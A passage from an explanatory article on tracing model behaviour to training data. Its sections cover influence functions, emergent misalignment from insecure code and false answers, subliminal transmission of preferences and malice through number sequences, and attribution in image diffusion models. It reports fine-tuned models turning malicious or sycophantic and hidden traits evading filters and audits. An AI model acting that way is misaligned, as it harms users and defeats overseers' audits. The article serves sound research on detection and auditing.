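so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). Multiplying this by the gradient of φ gives the change in the behaviour, ε · I(z).

For example, suppose a model with a single weight θ is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with the loss ½(θ − z)² averaged over the three. The best θ is their mean, 3, and H is 1. If φ is θ, the influence of the 6 is 6 − 3 = 3. When the 6 receives an extra weight of 0.1, the formula gives θ = 3.30, and the true value is 3.27. Deleting the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/3, for which the formula gives 2, but the true value is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. Influence functions are accurate for small changes in weighting and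 less so for large ones. They also assume that training has reached the lowest point of the loss. For a language model, H would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so researchers use a compressed approximation.

### Directing influence at a feature

When training examples are scored by their influence on one test answer, the scores can reflect parts of the answer unrelated to the behaviour being studied. *Concept Influence* gives the example of a violent answer about revenge that also mentions identity checks and freedom of speech. For this answer, an ordinary influence function pointed to groups of training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

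The paper's remedy is to change φ. It replaces the loss on the answer with the strength of a feature:

φ(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

where a is the model's activity at one layer for a test input x, and v is the direction of the feature. The score then estimates how much a training example pushes the model's activity towards v. The direction can come from an SAE or from another method. The main experiments used a direction for "evil". With this direction, the groups with the most influence on the revenge answer concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

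To test the scores, the researchers made four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, mistakes in mathematics or objectionable opinions. They ranked the examples by influence and retrained the model on different parts of the ranking. A language model rated the retrained models' answers as less evil when the highest-scoring examples had been removed, and more evil when only those examples had been kept. Influence functions targeting the feature worked better than ordinary ones on all four datasets.

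After training on the full mixture with insecure code, the model scored only about 1 for maliciousness on a scale from 0 to 100, so removing examples could improve the score very little. But training on a small subset of high-influence examples raised the score roughly tenfold. Some flawed programs therefore did much more than others to make the model malicious, a difference that sorting the code into secure and insecure would not have revealed.

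A much faster method gave competitive results on some of the datasets. It multiplies the model's activity on each training example by v and needs no gradients. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. On the mathematical mistakes, however, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, because it measures only the model's activity before training, and a wrong sum doesn't look evil at that stage.

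Retraining the model gives stronger evidence than ranking the examples alone, although it tests groups of examples, not their individual scores. The analysis identifies the programs that push the model towards "evil" but doesn't explain why flaws in a program would have that effect.

### Why flawed code might raise the feature

Researchers have found features that causally affect emergent misalignment. Adding certain features makes several unrelated models malicious, subtracting features can make misaligned models behave, and random features from the same pool have almost no effect. Less is known about the inside of ChatGPT in the goblin case. Researchers still need to explain why training on flawed code would affect these features.

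Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is likely to give bad answers, so strengthening it lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data. The model also acquires that character's views on dictators. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes more generally that pretraining teaches a model to simulate diverse characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This accounts for the educational control, because a teacher who supplies flawed code on request need not be malicious. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also blurs the differences between the characters a model can play.

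But a model could also lower its loss by learning only to write flawed code. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution is easier for training to reach because it is more efficient and more stable. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, but they ran this test on only one model and one dataset.

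Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an unmodified Qwen model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity gave a few directions that were similar across four subjects, including code. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activity throughout. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the unmodified model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

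The directions therefore existed before the model was trained on bad advice, and its misalignment depended on them. But removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The experiment shows that this model used the directions to learn that behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour spreads to other subjects.

Another of Nadaf's experiments comes closer to that question by measuring whether the first training step would make malicious answers to unrelated questions more probable relative to harmless ones. A step on insecure code did this about 7 per cent more than a step on identical code with an educational request, a small but statistically clear difference. However, a step on ordinary, harmless chat did this even more than a step on insecure code. The first step alone therefore can't explain why insecure code makes models malicious and ordinary chat doesn't.

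### False answers and distance from the training data

In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues propose that misalignment arises when training makes a model state things that it still represents as false. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. After training on slightly wrong mathematics solutions, 4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60 per cent after training on the most absurd solutions.

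In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model a false version of one recent event at a time. They generated the training answers using two different prompts. The first told the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, while the second described a world in which it was true. They removed the prompts before training, so only ordinary questions and answers remained. For 11 of the 12 events, answers from the first prompt caused more misalignment than answers from the second. After training, the researchers used a probe, a formula that estimates from a model's activity whether it represents a statement as true. Across events, misalignment rose with how strongly the model still represented the original fact as true. For answers from the first prompt, the correlation was 0.96 if one exceptional event is left out.

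Screening the data did not reveal this difference. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the examples in any of the false datasets, but most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice used for comparison. Directions for traits such as dishonesty detected the falsehoods, but about equally for both versions.

This account adds a reason why a particular character might emerge, since someone who states what they know to be false is dishonest. It fits insecure code if the model represents the code as flawed while presenting it as good, but the experiments did not include code. The two kinds of dataset also differ in wording, so the surviving belief may not be the only relevant difference between them.

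In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a general evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to the data drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that was only instructed to be evil did not consistently show this pattern. The correlations look stronger than they would for single prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that worked best.

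They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment on average, even though the content stayed the same. The direction associated with misalignment depended on the training data. In Olmo, an open model, the direction from insecure code was almost perpendicular to the one from bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3 per cent.

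This is good evidence against a single evil direction that every dataset strengthens. It is weaker evidence against the account of Wang and colleagues, who had found ten features, with a distinct pattern among them in the model trained on code. Distance from the training data may predict where a learned behaviour will spread, but it would do so for any behaviour, so it doesn't explain why training on flawed code makes a model malicious and not, for instance, careless.

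Some apparent findings about how models become misaligned and recover also depend on details of the training data. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on secure code brought the misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a Qwen model recover even faster, after only 40 examples of good financial advice. At first the model also seemed immune to further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could make the model misaligned again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes, but they found that the two did not consistently occur together.

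Even with access to the model and the dataset, researchers can only partly predict which questions will get malicious answers. Zhang and colleagues based their predictions on the model's activity on each question before fine-tuning. Their formulas accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers were.

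## Number sequences that pass on a preference

Readers can find the flaws in the insecure code. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, however, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) changed a model's behaviour with training data in which nobody could find anything related to the change. They call this subliminal learning. It occurs in distillation, where developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

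### An owl prompt and 10,000 lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher and the student both started as GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told the teacher in a system prompt that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 replies, such as "285, 574, 384". They filtered out every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the required format, drew 10,000 of the remaining replies at random, and fine-tuned the student on them without the owl prompt.

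The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Results were similar for the other nine animals and trees. Training the student on numbers from a teacher without a system prompt had no such effect, and numbers from teachers with other favourites did not make it choose owls more often, so the format of the data can't explain the change. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so their order matters.

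Cloud and colleagues also tested a more serious trait, using as the teacher a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed all replies containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A student trained on the remaining replies still gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time to neutral questions such as "hey I feel bored". Students of teachers trained on secure code, or on the educational version of the insecure code, stayed below 1 per cent. Training on the malicious teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems led to a rate of about 8 per cent, although the researchers had kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless. These rates may be higher than in ordinary conversation, because the test questions ended with instructions that made them resemble the training data.

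### Reading the numbers

Model-written answers probably helped to spread a habit in the goblin case too, but OpenAI could search those answers for a word. The number sequences contain no such word, so Cloud and colleagues tried other ways to find the trait. They found no sign of it when they read the most common replies and, according to their earlier summary, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), many individual examples. A language model asked to classify the data by trait did no better than chance. They also put the number sequences into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training on them, but the model did not name the teacher's animal more often, even with the whole dataset in the prompt.

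Changing the student model is a better test than any of these searches. If the numbers contained references to owls that the researchers had missed, a different model should be able to learn the preference from them too. But preferences did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from another developer, or between most pairs of OpenAI models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other. According to an OpenAI developer, these two started from the same weights.

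The researchers know what caused the student's preference because they wrote the teacher's prompt, and the control datasets confirm it. But they can't point to a number sequence that is about owls. What the student learns from the data depends on its initial weights.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this dependence, and a model with two weights is enough to show the idea. For an input x, the model's output is w · x. The student's weights are w and the teacher's are w + εd, where d is the direction in which earlier training moved the teacher and ε is a small number. On input x, their outputs differ by ε(x · d). If the loss is half the squared difference, one step of imitation changes the student's weights by

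Δw = ηε (x · d) x

Multiplying this by d shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

Δw · d = ηε (x · d)²

A square is never negative, so no input can move the student the opposite way.

Suppose both models start with the weights (1, 1), and the input (1, 2) stands for a question about owls. A training step that raises the teacher's output on this question moves its weights along d = (1, 2). With ε = 0.1, the weights become (1.1, 1.2), and the teacher's output on the owl question rises from 3 to 3.5.

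The student receives only x = (3, −1), which stands for a number sequence, and never the owl question. Here x · d = 3 − 2 = 1, and the outputs are 2.1 for the teacher and 2 for the student. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.03, −0.01), whose product with d is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. The student's output on the owl question therefore rises from 3 to 3.01. Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, which lowers this output by 0.02, but the change in its first weight raises it by 0.03.

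If the student instead starts with the weights (2, 0), its output on x is 6. Imitating the teacher's output of 2.1 lowers the student's output on the owl question from 2 to 1.61. Without the teacher's owl training, the student's output would have fallen to 1.60. Nearly all of the gap between the two models comes from their different starting weights, so the student learns almost nothing about owls.

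The theorem extends this to neural networks in general, provided the teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one sufficiently small gradient step on any differentiable loss, and the student takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs, using squared error or cross-entropy. The student must then also improve on the teacher's loss, whatever inputs it was trained on, unless the two changes in weights are exactly perpendicular, as they would be for x = (2, −1) in the example.

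The owl experiment doesn't meet these conditions. The student took many steps and learned from sampled, filtered tokens instead of the teacher's full outputs. In the main version, the teacher's preference came from a prompt, so the two models started with the same weights. Cloud and colleagues got similar results with a teacher fine-tuned to favour an animal, which is closer to the theorem's conditions. But the theorem gives only the direction of the change, and an improvement can be too small to notice.

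Researchers trained a small classifier, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits and gave it 50 extra outputs that played no part in its training. They then trained a student with the same starting weights as the teacher to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student became good at recognising digits without having been trained on any images of them. A student with different starting weights did not, unless the researchers first trained it to imitate the teacher's original outputs.

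### Why the student needs so many numbers

The two-weight model also helps explain why thousands of examples are needed. Suppose the student learns from (3, −1) and (1, 1). Its first steps on these inputs are proportional to (3, −1) and (3, 3), which average to (3, 1), 45 degrees away from d. If the student keeps training on both inputs, it will still reach the teacher's weights, because no other weights give the right output for both.

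In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) found much the same in two language models. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a known vector to its activations, then trained only a vector in the student, so they could measure how closely the two matched. The student's first gradient was poorly aligned with the teacher's vector, whether the student trained on sampled tokens or on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. After many steps of training on the full probabilities, the student's vector matched the teacher's almost exactly with a few hundred sequences. With sampled tokens, it remained well short of a match even with tens of thousands.

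A few hundred sequences therefore contained enough contexts to identify the trait. Sampled tokens are a problem because each is a single random draw from the teacher's probabilities. Training repeatedly on the same draws amplifies their random errors, while new draws average them out. This result applies to a trait that is one added vector, and researchers disagree about whether a prompt works like that.

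### Where the signal is and what the student copies

The teacher's prompt must change the numbers slightly, or students of different teachers would turn out alike. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zur and colleagues suggested certain words and numbers are entangled, so that making "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable. Schrodi and colleagues later found that preferences still passed to the student without these entangled numbers in the data. They proposed that the signal lies in a few divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. When they excluded these tokens from the loss, the effect mostly disappeared.

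That experiment locates the signal in the data but doesn't explain how a few unusual numbers become a preference for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the teacher's prompt acts roughly like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. To find the teacher's vector, they averaged the difference in its activity with and without the trait in its prompt. They then tested it in two ways:

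- They removed the vector from the teacher's activity but kept the prompt. The resulting numbers passed on almost none of the preference.
- They removed the prompt and added the vector. The resulting numbers did pass on the preference.

The researchers also measured the average change that training had made to the student's activity. Adding this change to the original model's activity produced the preference without any training. Undoing it in the student removed more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

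This explanation also helps predict which preferences students acquire. Blank and colleagues steered the original model with vectors for 16 animals and recorded how often it named each animal. These rates had a rank correlation of 0.752 with how often the trained students named the same animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering had no effect and the students did not acquire the preference. The explanation also accounts for failures to pass on preferences between different models. A vector for cats may shift number probabilities in ways that depend on accidents of one model's weights, and another model's vector for cats would shift them differently.

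Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute that a single vector is enough. They compared students of prompted teachers with students of teachers steered with an added vector. Both groups acquired the preference. In students of steered teachers, the change in activity closely matched the teacher's vector at the layer where they had added it, but in students of prompted teachers it did not match clearly at any layer. They conclude that a student imitates the teacher's activity in fine detail, including how the trait was introduced.

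For prompted teachers, the comparison with the teacher's vector is weaker evidence than it looks. Hadley and Gultepe calculated the vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the prompt that gave the teacher its preference for cats, and the two methods could produce different directions. But Hadley and Gultepe also ran a test that doesn't depend on how the teacher's vector is calculated, in which they froze the student's weights and trained only a vector on the numbers. The trained vector produced a stronger preference than ordinary fine-tuning when the numbers came from steered teachers, but no reliable preference when they came from prompted teachers.

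This result conflicts with the claim that one vector is generally enough, but the two groups mostly used different models, and Hadley and Gultepe trained their vector at only one layer. Running both sets of tests on the same students would help resolve the conflict. The findings on divergence tokens are compatible with either account, since they concern where the signal is in the data and not what the student does with it.

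Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B students on data from teachers with 30 different traits in each of several categories, and measured how much each teacher's data raised the probability of every trait in its category. They also checked which measurements on the original model predicted these changes. The effects of steering with the vector from the teacher's prompt correlated with the actual changes at between 0.35 and 0.81, depending on the setting. Similarity between the numbers that two prompts favour did slightly worse in all 12 settings. The two measures based on entangled numbers did much worse, at between −0.13 and 0.44. This favours the vector over entanglement, although even the best measure leaves much of the variation unexplained.

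### Conditions that remove the effect

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and adds a small trainable correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. In Qwen2.5 7B, a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect became weak at very high ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect in three models when they trained all the weights.

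The theorem applies to full fine-tuning too, so it can't explain this difference. It also doesn't explain why Blank and colleagues found an effect only with methods that scale the gradient step separately for each weight, and none with the plain step. Without such scaling, a few weights with very large gradients obscured the signal. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't tell whether the results for GPT-4.1 nano depend on the same conditions.

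The effect can also depend on words that have nothing to do with the trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's usual system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". The student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers with that prompt and 12.9 per cent with an empty one. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else did not. An auditor who uses a different prompt from the one in training may therefore miss the student's preference.

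Students also do not always pick up their teacher's preference. Amjith and colleagues told some teachers in their prompts that they hated cats. Their students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 per cent for the original model. The students of cat-hating teachers seem to have learned mainly that cats were important. For the colour crimson, the difference between love and hate did pass on. Students named it as their favourite 65 per cent of the time if their teacher loved it and 3 per cent if their teacher hated it.

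### Using the model to search the data

A person reading the numbers doesn't have the model weights that connect them to owls, so some researchers use the original model to examine the data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt under which that model best predicts the dataset. They show that, on average over the data a teacher might produce, no prompt predicts the data better than the one used to generate it.

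Suppose a prompt about owls raises the probability of the digit 7 from 10 to 12 per cent. One digit says almost nothing about whether the teacher had the prompt. On average it adds 0.0021 to the logarithm of the odds:

0.12 · log(0.12 / 0.10) + 0.88 · log(0.88 / 0.90) ≈ 0.0021

Over 10,000 digits this adds up to 21, which makes the data about a billion times as probable with the prompt as without it. Someone who counted the digits would also notice the extra 7s, but would have no reason to connect them with owls. One can find that connection by giving the model the owl prompt and seeing that it produces more 7s. It is hard to find the right prompt among all possible ones, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts have no method that is certain to succeed.

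Researchers can also examine how the original model responds internally to the data. Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the trait in the model's average activations on the numbers. They learned more from the gradients, which show how training on the numbers would change the model. When the data came from steered teachers, the gradients pointed partly in the direction of the teacher's vector, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama. The gradients revealed nothing useful for data from prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe had the correct vectors for comparison and doubt that they could have identified the animals without them.

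Given the activation result, dataset inspection would probably miss these numbers if it ranked training examples by how strongly they activate a feature, as the faster method for tracing "evil" training data does.

### Finding the trait after training

Amjith and colleagues developed a weight lens, which compares a trained student's weights with those of the original model. It measures how strongly the change in the weights writes along the direction for each of 12,688 English words. They tested it on 30 students with hidden preferences for animals or colours. The correct word ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the cat students, "kitten" came first, and for one teal student it was "turquoise". The lens also distinguished students with a trait from students trained on neutral numbers. It was much more reliable than comparing the probabilities of the students' answers.

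Students' behaviour often shows similar near misses. Zhao and Zhong found that in 75.3 per cent of cases, another trait's log-probability rose more than that of the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". An auditor who finds a new preference for green should therefore not assume that the teacher's prompt mentioned green.

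Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, describe a method that, unlike the weight lens, doesn't need a list of candidate words. They had the same teacher produce data for ten tasks, including number sequences, code and news summaries, and trained a separate student on each. The students learn different skills, but the teacher's trait should change their weights in much the same way, so the method looks for the direction of weight change that is most consistent across the students.

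When the researchers removed this direction from a student trained on a task they had left out of the search, the preference disappeared and task performance barely dropped. When they strongly amplified it, the model mentioned the teacher's animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An auditor could therefore find the trait without first guessing what it was. But the method always returns some direction, even if the teacher had no hidden trait, so someone still has to check what the direction does.

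### Traits that remain hard to detect

Animals and colours suit such tools because each corresponds to a word. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) argues that the right test depends on which part of the model carries the trait. In one experiment he excluded a company's name from the student's training targets, but the student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average. The teacher had also made tokens with output embeddings similar to the name's more probable, and these carried the preference to the student. The teacher and student didn't need to share starting weights, so Cloud and colleagues' condition doesn't hold for every kind of hidden transfer. An auditor can detect this kind after training because the name has become unusually probable.

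Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, was harder to find. Madl excluded the words that mark agreement and correction from the training targets, but the student still acquired about 63 per cent of the teacher's effect. Four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two families of models. The habit depends on what the user has just claimed, so an auditor cannot look for it by checking the probability of a single word. Comparing students across tasks may not help either, because a habit that appears only in some situations may not change the weights consistently. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences, with the same teacher prompt for every task, and left conditional traits to future work.

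## Generated images and the training images they resemble

The training image that most resembles a generated image may not be its source. A search of the training data always returns a nearest match, which often looks like a convincing source. But in August 2026, two researchers from MIT reported that they could often remove the most similar image from the training data and still get almost the same output.

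Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, the computer adds random noise to a training picture, and the network estimates the original from the noisy version. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the original, averaged over all the pictures and over noise levels from faint to overwhelming. To generate a picture, the computer starts from pure noise, moves the pixels part of the way towards the network's estimate, and repeats this at decreasing noise levels until no noise remains. If the procedure adds no further randomness, a given model always produces the same picture from the same starting noise, so researchers can compare the pictures that two models produce from it.

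### The nearest training picture

Similarity-based attribution measures the distance between a generated image and every training image, and labels the closest one as its source. The distance can be geometric, based on differences between pixel values, or semantic, based on what the images depict.

Comparing a generated picture with the training pictures it most resembles works well when the model has nearly copied one of them. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, cite research in which models trained on about a billion pictures produced near-identical copies of some of them, at a rate of around one in a million. Two detailed pictures are very unlikely to match almost pixel for pixel by chance, so a near-copy is strong evidence that the model learned from that picture or a duplicate of it. Most outputs resemble their nearest training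 picture much more loosely, which is weaker evidence. A larger collection is more likely to contain something similar to any given picture, whether or not the model learned from the similar one.

### Removing a picture without retraining

Retraining a model without each picture in turn is infeasible for a large collection, so Dai and Gifford use an ensemble of diffusion models trained on different but overlapping parts of the data. The ensemble averages its members' estimates at each step of generating an image. To remove a picture, the researchers switch off every member trained on it, which they call ablation.

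They also have to avoid removing other pictures by accident. They therefore assign each picture to a different set of members and make all the sets the same size. Four members are enough for six pictures:

| Picture | Members trained on it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

Switching off members 1 and 2 removes picture A completely. Members 3 and 4 remain, and every other picture was used to train at least one of them. This works for any picture because a set of members cannot contain a different set of the same size. The number of possible sets grows very quickly as members are added. An earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), used 22 members for most of its ensembles, each trained on about half the data. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 members out of 22, so 22 models can replace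 hundreds of thousands.

The researchers remove one source at a time, which can be a single picture, all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. For each removal they generate a new picture from the original noise. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any removal causes:

CR = maxₛ d(y, yₛ)

Here y is the original output, yₛ is the output without source s, and d is the distance between them. If the radius is small, no single source made much difference to the output.

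Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 pictures from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, clothes, celebrities and artworks. The average radius fell as the number of training pictures N rose, roughly following a power law:

CR ≈ c · N⁻ᵏ

where c and k are positive constants. The law fitted geometric distances well (R² = 0.85) and semantic distances less closely (R² = 0.59). The researchers call the trend attribution decay, and they found it for pictures, people and artists.

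Switching off part of an ensemble is not quite the same as retraining, so they checked the result with ordinary diffusion models. They trained one model on 256 digits, another on 1,024, and one more for each digit that could be left out of either set, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius was again smaller for the larger dataset. One picture in 8,192 is a smaller share of the data than one in 256, which could explain the difference, so they also divided the digits into 96 groups and removed a whole group each time to keep the share constant. The radius still fell as the dataset grew. It also fell when they showed the models each picture equally often in training.

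Ablation probably exaggerates a source's effect, because it usually switches off about half of the members, which can change the output even if the source was unimportant. Small radii are therefore more informative than large ones.

In one ensemble, which made digits from purely black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same whichever source the researchers removed. The conditions favoured this result because, according to Dai and Gifford's earlier paper, each member of the ensemble had seen only about a tenth of the data, so removing a source switched off about 2 of the 20 members instead of half.

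### A painting that made little difference

An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose closest training image, by geometric distance, was *View of Castel Gandolfo*, an eighteenth-century painting by Thomas Jones. Attribution based on similarity would therefore treat Jones as the source. Dai and Gifford switched off every member of the ensemble trained on any of his work and generated again from the same noise. The new picture was largely unchanged, so Jones's paintings were not necessary to produce it.

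One ensemble of image-generating models was trained on only 1,336 artworks. The training image closest to one of its outputs was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. With Campin's works removed, the ensemble produced a clearly different picture. Campin's paintings may well have influenced the original output, but this comparison alone can't establish that, because removing another artist's works from such a small collection might have changed the picture just as much.

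To estimate how often similarity names the wrong source, the researchers remove the matched source, generate again, and search the full collection once more. If the new output still matches the removed source, the model did not need that source to produce the resemblance. They call the frequency of this result p₁. The match can also change merely because ablation disturbs the output, so they measure p₂, how often the match stays the same after they remove a different source at random. The false attribution rate is

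FAR = p₁ / p₂

Suppose a match survives in 60 of 100 cases when its own source is removed, and in 80 of 100 when another source is removed. The estimated rate of false matches is then 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 per cent. The formula assumes that removing another source is as likely to change a correct match as a false one. The rate tended to rise with the size of the training set, for both geometric and semantic distance. It rose faster for some collections than others, so there is no single training-set size at which similarity stops being useful.

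Visual similarity was only a rough guide to influence, even with 384 training pictures. For each of 1,024 outputs, Dai and Gifford listed the eight training pictures that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one picture for 283 outputs when they retrained the model and 272 when they used ablation, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The similar counts are some evidence that ablation is a fair substitute for retraining.

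### Dependence on the data as a whole

Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing an output to one picture, person or artist is practically impossible for today's diffusion models, which goes well beyond their data. Some commercial models have learned from about a billion pictures, thousands of times more than the largest ensemble learned from, and none is an ensemble of this kind. In their earlier paper, Dai and Gifford extended the trend to 100 million pictures and predicted changes too small to see, but a trend fitted to much smaller collections may not continue that far. The trend is also an average, so a model can still occasionally produce a near-copy with a clear source.

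Removing one source at a time can also miss the influence of duplicated images. If a collection contains the same photograph twice, credited to two photographers, the model may still reproduce it after either copy is removed. The test will then attribute the picture to neither photographer, although the model would not have made it without at least one of the copies. Dai and Gifford suspect that something similar happens on a large scale, because many training pictures share useful features. If they are right, removing duplicates from the data could make outputs easier to attribute, even though it generally reduces copying.

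An average also depends on all the data without depending much on any one item. According to the Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, at moderate to high noise levels a network's estimates largely follow two statistics of the whole training set. One is the mean picture. The other is the covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. Removing picture xᵢ from a collection of N pictures changes the mean μ by

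(μ − xᵢ) / (N − 1)

If a pixel in that picture is 100 levels brighter than average, the mean at that pixel falls by 0.39 in a collection of 256 pictures and by 0.0006 in a collection of 162,770. Replacing the whole collection could change the mean completely.

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* notes that models built in different ways tend to produce similar pictures when trained on the same data. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, cite a stronger result, in which models trained on separate parts of one dataset made nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Because these models shared no training pictures, the similarity must have come from the general statistics of the dataset or from the design of the networks.

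Dai and Gifford suggest that a company in a copyright dispute might use a small radius to argue that its model had not needed access to a particular work. But the result doesn't imply that the artists collectively contributed nothing. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), expects that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

### Known origins and measured effects

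Attribution may still work for groups of examples. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Behavior to Provenance* by removing groups from data whose origins they knew. The models they studied make predictions from tables, not images, and were trained on 5,000 artificial tasks. The program that generated the tasks recorded how it made each one, including whether it planted a misleading shortcut.

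The researchers scored the tasks with several attribution methods, then retrained the model without some of the tasks. They measured performance on 22 real datasets with ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Removing the 250 tasks that influence functions ranked highest lowered the score by 0.013, while removing 250 random tasks lowered it by 0.002. Removing the 250 lowest-ranked tasks raised it by 0.003.

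The table compares three of the methods. The first column shows how much more the score fell when the researchers removed a method's top 500 tasks than when they removed 500 random ones. For the second column, the researchers used each method to rank tasks by how much they had made the model rely on shortcuts. The column shows how common shortcut tasks were among the top 250, relative to their share of all tasks. The third column shows the rank correlation between a method's scores in different runs.

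| Method | Extra effect of removal | Shortcut tasks near the top | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 1.60 times | 0.85 |
| TracIn | 0.002 | 1.81 times | 0.80 |
| Similarity | −0.005 | 1.00 times | 0.70 |

Influence functions were better than TracIn at finding the tasks that mattered, even among shortcut tasks alone. TracIn's list still looks the most plausible judging by the tasks' origin, since it contains the most shortcut tasks. Similarity gave fairly consistent scores from run to run, but removing the tasks it picked did less harm than removing tasks at random. Bouadi and colleagues therefore treat plausible origin, effect under retraining and stability as separate properties. Instability can also be harmless, because two runs may learn the same thing from different, interchangeable examples.

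The differences are small and come from one small model, so the same ranking of methods may not hold for image generators. But the Jones painting is a similar case, with a plausible origin and little measurable effect.

### Why a perfect learner would only copy

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) offer a theory of how a diffusion model turns noise into a new picture, a process none of these tests describes. Their theory starts from the fact that a network that minimised its loss perfectly would never produce anything new.

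Leaving aside a rescaling that many models apply, the best possible estimate for a noisy picture x is a weighted average of the training pictures:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

The weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

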